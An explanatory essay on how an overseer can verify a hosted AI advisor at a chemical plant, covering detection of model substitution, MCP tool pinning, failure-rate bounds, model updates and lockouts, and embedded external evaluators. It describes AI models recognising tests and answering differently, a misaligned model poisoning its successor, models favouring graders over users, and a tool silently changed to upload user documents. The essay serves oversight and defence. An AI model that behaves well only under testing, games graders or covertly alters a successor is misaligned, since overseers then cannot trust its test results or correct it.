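A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect this. The auditor runs the advertised model herself and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look out of place.

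When a substitute answered an average of 20 out of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of 26 honest endpoints. Three independent audits, each with a 69% chance of success, would miss a substitution about 3% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method never detected it at this rate of substitution, so repeating the audit would not have helped.

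An overseer can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models other than Meta's LLaMA hidden instructions saying they were LLaMA, and the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable. Questions about technical details such as size got correct answers less than 5% of the time. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell full-precision copies of a model from quantized ones, using 10,000 answers from each version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

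The risk is greatest with resellers that do not disclose where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints, eight from each of three such resellers, by sending specially chosen questions and matching the answers against a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, this method missed 5% of swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. Model equality testing missed 18.67% of swaps in the same trial.

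One of the resellers advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score almost the same on a set of graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but differ more on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%). An overseer who had stored only the science score could easily have missed such a swap, so a record of the model's individual answers is more useful than a total score.

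### Pinning the tools an advisor uses

An advisor's answers can also change because one of its tools has changed. Many AI agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool comes with a description that the model reads to decide when and how to use it.

*ETDI* (2025) warns that software typically asks users to approve a tool once, often based on its name, and does not check the full definition again. In its example, a user approves a program called Daily Wallpaper. The developer later changes it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds, but keeps the same name and version number.

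Tool pinning uses the method of SSH's `known_hosts` file to catch such changes. The software hashes a tool's description when the user approves it, stores the hash and compares it with the hashes of later versions. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that does this. Code listed by Socket, a software security company, hashes each tool's title, description and input format, and comes with advice that developers have a person review the first version.

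Developers have to choose which parts of a tool's definition to include in the hash, since anything left out can change without a warning. FastMCP's developer guide *Tool Fingerprinting* gives no standard hash because some applications need to check only the input format, while others also need the description or version.

Even a complete hash of a tool's definition doesn't show what the tool does. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed without a change in version number. Such changes may be harmless, but a check of the description would miss them.

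Chen and colleagues record a tool's responses when someone first approves it. Later, their software secretly picks some of the recorded requests, sends them again and compares the results. In a trial with an AI agent, altered tools affected 15 of 16 tasks without this check and 9 with it. Two altered tools always passed because none of the recorded requests triggered their new behaviour. The method also cannot detect a tool that copies the user's data elsewhere but returns the usual response.

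### What a match leaves open

Matching records are good evidence that the overseer is dealing with the same system as before, but not that its advice was ever good. Records can also match when the system has changed in a way that matters. Besides its weights, a hosted advisor relies on instructions that the provider writes and the user normally doesn't see. A hash of the weights would not reveal a change to those instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

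The plant's overseer could reduce this risk by running the advisor herself and hashing its instructions, settings and tool definitions along with the weights. She would still have to test the quality of its advice, because a matching hash only shows that the combination she tested is still in use.

### A first check with 200 cases

Suppose an overseer gives the advisor 200 independent cases, has an engineer grade the answers, and finds no failures. If the advisor's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, an advisor answering 20 questions a night would give a bad answer about every three nights.

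That may be too often for a chemical plant. If no case fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so she would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to lower it to 1 in 10,000, or one bad answer every 500 nights. A single failure among the 200 cases would raise the bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the questions the advisor will face. This is easy to get wrong here, because the cooling system asks for help only when it is unsure. The advisor could pass a test made up of ordinary operating decisions and still fail often on the harder questions it receives. Past questions that the system referred to the engineer would make a better test.

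The cases also have to be independent. If the overseer writes ten variations on each of 20 situations, and the advisor always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, she has only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 14%.

Someone must also be able to recognise a bad answer. If the engineer notices only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles to about 3%. Using another AI to grade the answers would save work, but the overseer would then have to trust that AI's grades.

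Once the advisor has passed an initial check, a record of its behaviour becomes more useful. The overseer can keep relying on the original result as long as later checks show the same system with the same instructions and the questions remain similar.

### If the advisor can recognise a test

Test results are less informative if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions, send them to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

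A language model may also notice signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a question that appeared in its training data. Noticing them does no harm if the model would have given the same answer anyway, but the overseer cannot tell from a perfect score whether it would have.

Suppose the advisor recognises 80% of the test cases and always answers those correctly, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 20% can reveal a failure. After 200 passes, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use must therefore be divided by 0.2, which raises it from about 1.5% to about 7.4%. If the advisor recognises every test, even 30,000 passes put no limit on how often it fails in real use. The overseer needs to know the recognition rate to make this correction, and she probably doesn't.

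She can make tests harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues keep their choice of test requests secret, and Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making test traffic look like ordinary users' traffic. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors endpoints with natural-language prompts, which are probably harder to single out than random characters.

A better option for the plant is to test the advisor on real questions as they arise. For ten nights, the cooling system could send each uncertain decision to both the engineer and the advisor, but act only on the engineer's answer. The overseer could then compare their answers in 200 real cases without having let the advisor control anything. The advisor might still detect the trial if its instructions or the format of the questions differed from normal use, so the overseer should keep both the same when the trial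 ends.

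## Updates, workload and lockout when the advisor is an AI

This kind of trial tests only one version of the advisor, which the provider will probably replace within months. The overseer's stored record then stops matching, much as a stored host key does after an administrator reinstalls a server. Unlike a new host key, which doesn't change the server's work, a new model may give different advice.

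### When a new version breaks the match

A good record stops matching after any change to the model, whether the new version is worse, better or about the same. Models change often. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 by September. An overseer who follows one provider's main releases might reasonably plan for four a year.

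She can check each new version afresh, accept the old advisor's word for it, or stay with the version she has already checked.

If she asks the old advisor to grade its successor's answers, she is back to transitive trust, with the old advisor as the intermediary. This resembles key rotation in OpenSSH but is weaker, because the old advisor could misjudge whether the new one gives good advice, whereas a server only has to prove that it holds the new key.

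An AI advisor could also introduce faults into its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mentions the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might try to poison its successor while the misaligned model is in internal use at the company. An overseer who lets each advisor approve the next would be relying on the party with the best opportunity to pass on a fault.

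She can limit this risk by checking every fourth version herself. If her own check is perfect, each of the three recommendations in between is 95% reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that her current advisor is sound never falls below 0.95³, or about 86%.

Staying with the old version requires no new check, and a plant whose equipment hasn't changed may gain little from a newer model. But the old version keeps its faults, and if a provider hosts it, the provider decides how long it remains available. The plant can make that decision itself only if it has a copy of the weights on its own computers.

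### How many hours checking takes

Suppose an overseer uses four advisors, each with four new versions a year, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to grade one answer. She has 16 versions to check. If no answer fails, the workload depends on how low a failure rate she wants to establish:

| Cases per version | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Hours per version | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
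| 200 | 1.5% | 50 | 800 |
| 1,400 | 0.2% | 350 | 5,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7,500 | 120,000 |

If an engineer works 1,800 hours a year, the work in the first row would take almost half of one engineer's time, and the work in the last row would take 67 engineers. The 15-minute figure is a guess, and the totals don't include the work of finding suitable cases.

Looking for hidden misbehaviour takes longer still. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. That is 24 person-months, or about 3,600 hours, at one company.

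SSH and messaging users neglected much smaller tasks. The support staff Gutmann describes could not recall anyone calling to verify a changed key. In Vaziripour and colleagues' first study, the messaging users who did compare keys needed about 11 minutes. Even the quickest check in the table takes over 250 times as long as that.

Overseers will not necessarily neglect the check 250 times as often, because checking an advisor is part of their job and a company can forbid staff to use an unchecked version. Someone sharing holiday photos has no duty to compare keys and little to lose by not doing so.

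The more worrying similarity is that most checks will find nothing wrong. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one new version in 20 is worse than the overseer can accept. She will then meet fewer than one bad version a year, and at 800 hours of checking a year she will spend about 1,000 hours for each one she catches. After two years of good results, a manager could easily decide that a day of spot checks is enough. The pressure to cut back on checks would be greater if bad versions were rarer.

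Specialists don't report on every version either. METR lists nine model evaluations for 2025 and two for 2026. It has also moved towards assessing companies periodically, so the lower count isn't simply neglect. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

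An engineer overseeing an AI advisor can save time by reusing her old cases. If the new version recommends the same action as the old one in 180 of 200 cases, she only has to grade the 20 that differ. At 15 minutes per case, that takes five hours instead of 50. But a provider that has seen the old cases may have trained the new model on them, intentionally or not, so she also needs to grade some new cases after each update.

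### Who checks an automated tester?

Software can send thousands of questions overnight, and an ordinary program can grade the answers that are numbers or valve settings. The plant's harder questions may need judgment, in which case the overseer would need another AI to grade the responses.

She can test that grader directly by mixing 100 answers she knows to be bad into a batch. If the grader catches all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%. The test takes 25 hours if each bad answer takes 15 minutes to prepare. If the grader also changes four times a year, she spends 100 hours a year testing it. If supervising each of the 16 advisor checks takes ten hours, the total is 260 hours, about a third of the 800 needed to grade 200 cases per version by hand.

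This saves work, and it doesn't require trusting one AI just because another vouches for it without evidence. But it still depends on the planted errors resembling the ones the advisor makes. If the grader and advisor share a misconception about coolant pressure, and the engineer didn't plant an error about it, the grader will pass the advisor's mistake.

An advisor may also learn to please graders. Apollo Research reports that, in its work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. An overseer should therefore have a person grade some of the answers her software has approved, especially the persuasive ones.

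Tests also become less informative as models improve. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to measure its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic concluded from this that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

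METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. As an outside reviewer, METR found a weakness that rerunning the saturated tests would not have revealed. The overseer of a chemical plant is unlikely to get a similar review of her tests unless she pays for one.

### When the advisor disappears

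On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter, issued under US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

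Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and had been available for only three days. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon had been responding to a government request for feedback.

A careful overseer would have lost little, because she would still have been checking Fable 5 and using her previous advisor. Someone who had switched on the first day and given up the old advisor would have had no advisor for 19 days. At the chemical plant, with 20 uncertain decisions a night, that would have meant making 380 decisions without one.

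In one respect, this was worse than the lockouts caused by web pinning. Smashing Magazine's site was still running, and some readers could reach it, but nobody outside Anthropic could have restored Fable 5 by correcting a record. The additional safeguards may also have changed how the model answered, so an overseer who had checked it before 12 June would have had to find out whether her result still held.

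Companies also withdraw models for commercial reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access. The notice an overseer gets can therefore depend on how she buys the service as well as on the model.

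Suppose the overseer wants to check a new version on 1,400 real cases before she relies on it. At 20 questions a night, collecting them takes ten weeks. If the provider gives six weeks' notice before retiring the old version, and she starts checking the new one that day, she will have no verified advisor for four weeks, or 560 decisions.

More generally, if the check takes R weeks, the notice is N weeks, and the overseer starts k weeks before the notice, the gap is R − N − k weeks, or zero if that is negative. In this example, she can close the gap by starting four weeks before the notice. The rotation rule for pins likewise requires a site to announce its new key well before using it, but there the site's operator chooses when to switch. Here the provider chooses, and the overseer may not yet know the date when she needs to start checking.

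She could also stop after six weeks with 840 cases. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.36% instead of 0.21%, or at most one bad answer every 14 nights instead of every 23. A partly checked advisor may be acceptable for a few weeks if the engineer reviews the riskiest decisions.

### Trying the remedies from pinning

The equivalent of HPKP's backup pin is a second advisor that the overseer checks before she needs it. This adds to her workload because the backup also gets updates. If she last checked it five versions ago, it is close to the "untested backup" that Evans and colleagues warned about.

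A backup model from another provider can become unavailable at the same time. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by the government. This would have disrupted a plan to replace Fable 5 with OpenAI's latest model, though it alone would not have removed an older OpenAI model that the overseer had already checked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government had not published its framework for such models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A model that the plant runs itself is safer from this kind of withdrawal, though it may be less capable.

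The two advisors may also share a flaw. Suppose each gives a bad answer to 1.5% of questions and the overseer compares their answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about one question in 4,400, or once every 220 nights. If half of each advisor's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.75% of questions, or about once a week. They might give different bad answers, which would alert her, but two models trained on the same faulty manual could well give the same one.

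She can look for shared flaws by giving both advisors the same test and counting the questions that both get wrong. She learns almost nothing about shared flaws from a test with 200 cases and no failures. She would learn more from harder questions, even if the plant would never need to ask them.

If the provider offers both versions for a time, she can run the successor in a report-only trial, like the ten-night one alongside the engineer, while the old version stays in charge. This overlap is probably the most useful of the remedies, but the engineer still has to grade the answers, and rare emergencies may not come up during the trial. A contract could require the provider to keep the old version available for a minimum period, but it would not override a government order.

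An expiry date is a good way to keep the overseer from forgetting to recheck the advisor. If her approval lasts 26 weeks and a check takes ten, she has to start the next check by week 16. Without an expiry date, the advisor could stay in use for years because it once passed a test that no longer resembles its work. But a deadline can also cause a lockout, and a manager facing a lockout may approve the advisor without a proper check. When approval expires, the advisor should lose its authority to decide, and the plant should keep running with the engineer in charge.

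That requires a recovery route that works without the advisor. Smashing Magazine's corrected pins could not reach the readers who needed them, and an overseer would have a similar problem if the only instructions for returning control to the engineer were in a system the advisor operates. She should keep those instructions elsewhere, along with the test cases and the engineer's phone number.

The engineer must also still be able to make the decisions without the advisor. If 20 decisions take 15 minutes each, covering a night takes five hours, and covering the 19 days of the Fable 5 withdrawal would have taken 95 hours. An engineer who hasn't made these decisions for two years might be slow or wrong. Taking over one night a month would take 60 hours a year and would show whether the recovery route works. For a plant with one advisor and a qualified engineer, this seems a better use of the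 first 60 hours than checking a second advisor. An overseer whose advisor answers thousands of questions a night can't take over by hand, and so needs the second advisor more.

### Outside assessors as witnesses

An overseer testing a hosted advisor sees only its answers. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model miss much of the danger, because models may recognise tests and because some serious risks arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. It adds that risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Customers do not have the access needed to check these things.

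Some outside assessors now have part of that access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

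These assessors are only partly witnesses. Unlike the auditors of a messaging app's key record, METR weighs evidence and reaches a judgment, so an overseer who relies on its conclusion also relies on its competence. If she could see the evidence, she could check some of the reasoning herself.

Often she can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions were extensive. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster.

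A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but that it did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

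Byrne's argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the material secret. Until Anthropic shares it, even a parliament has to largely take METR's word for the findings.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own:

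| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that affect what outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
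| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sets its own priorities, but within agreed access to that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can see evidence that customers cannot.

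OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

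By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding. An overseer should not read an inconclusive report as a clean one. The right to describe refusals lets her distinguish an assessor who looked and found nothing from one who could not look.

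The assessors also depend on the companies they examine. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies.

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. The objection about independence is weaker because METR takes no payment for this work, criticised Anthropic's February report, and disclosed the extent of the redactions in its October assessment. But METR also works at OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what outsiders learn about both companies.

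An assessor's report is most useful to the plant's overseer on questions she cannot test, such as whether training rewarded deception. It won't cover how the advisor handles cooling problems. The report may also be about an internal model or an earlier version, so before she relies on it, she needs the provider to state which version the assessors examined and how it differs from the one she uses. She has to trust the provider on this unless the assessor confirms it.
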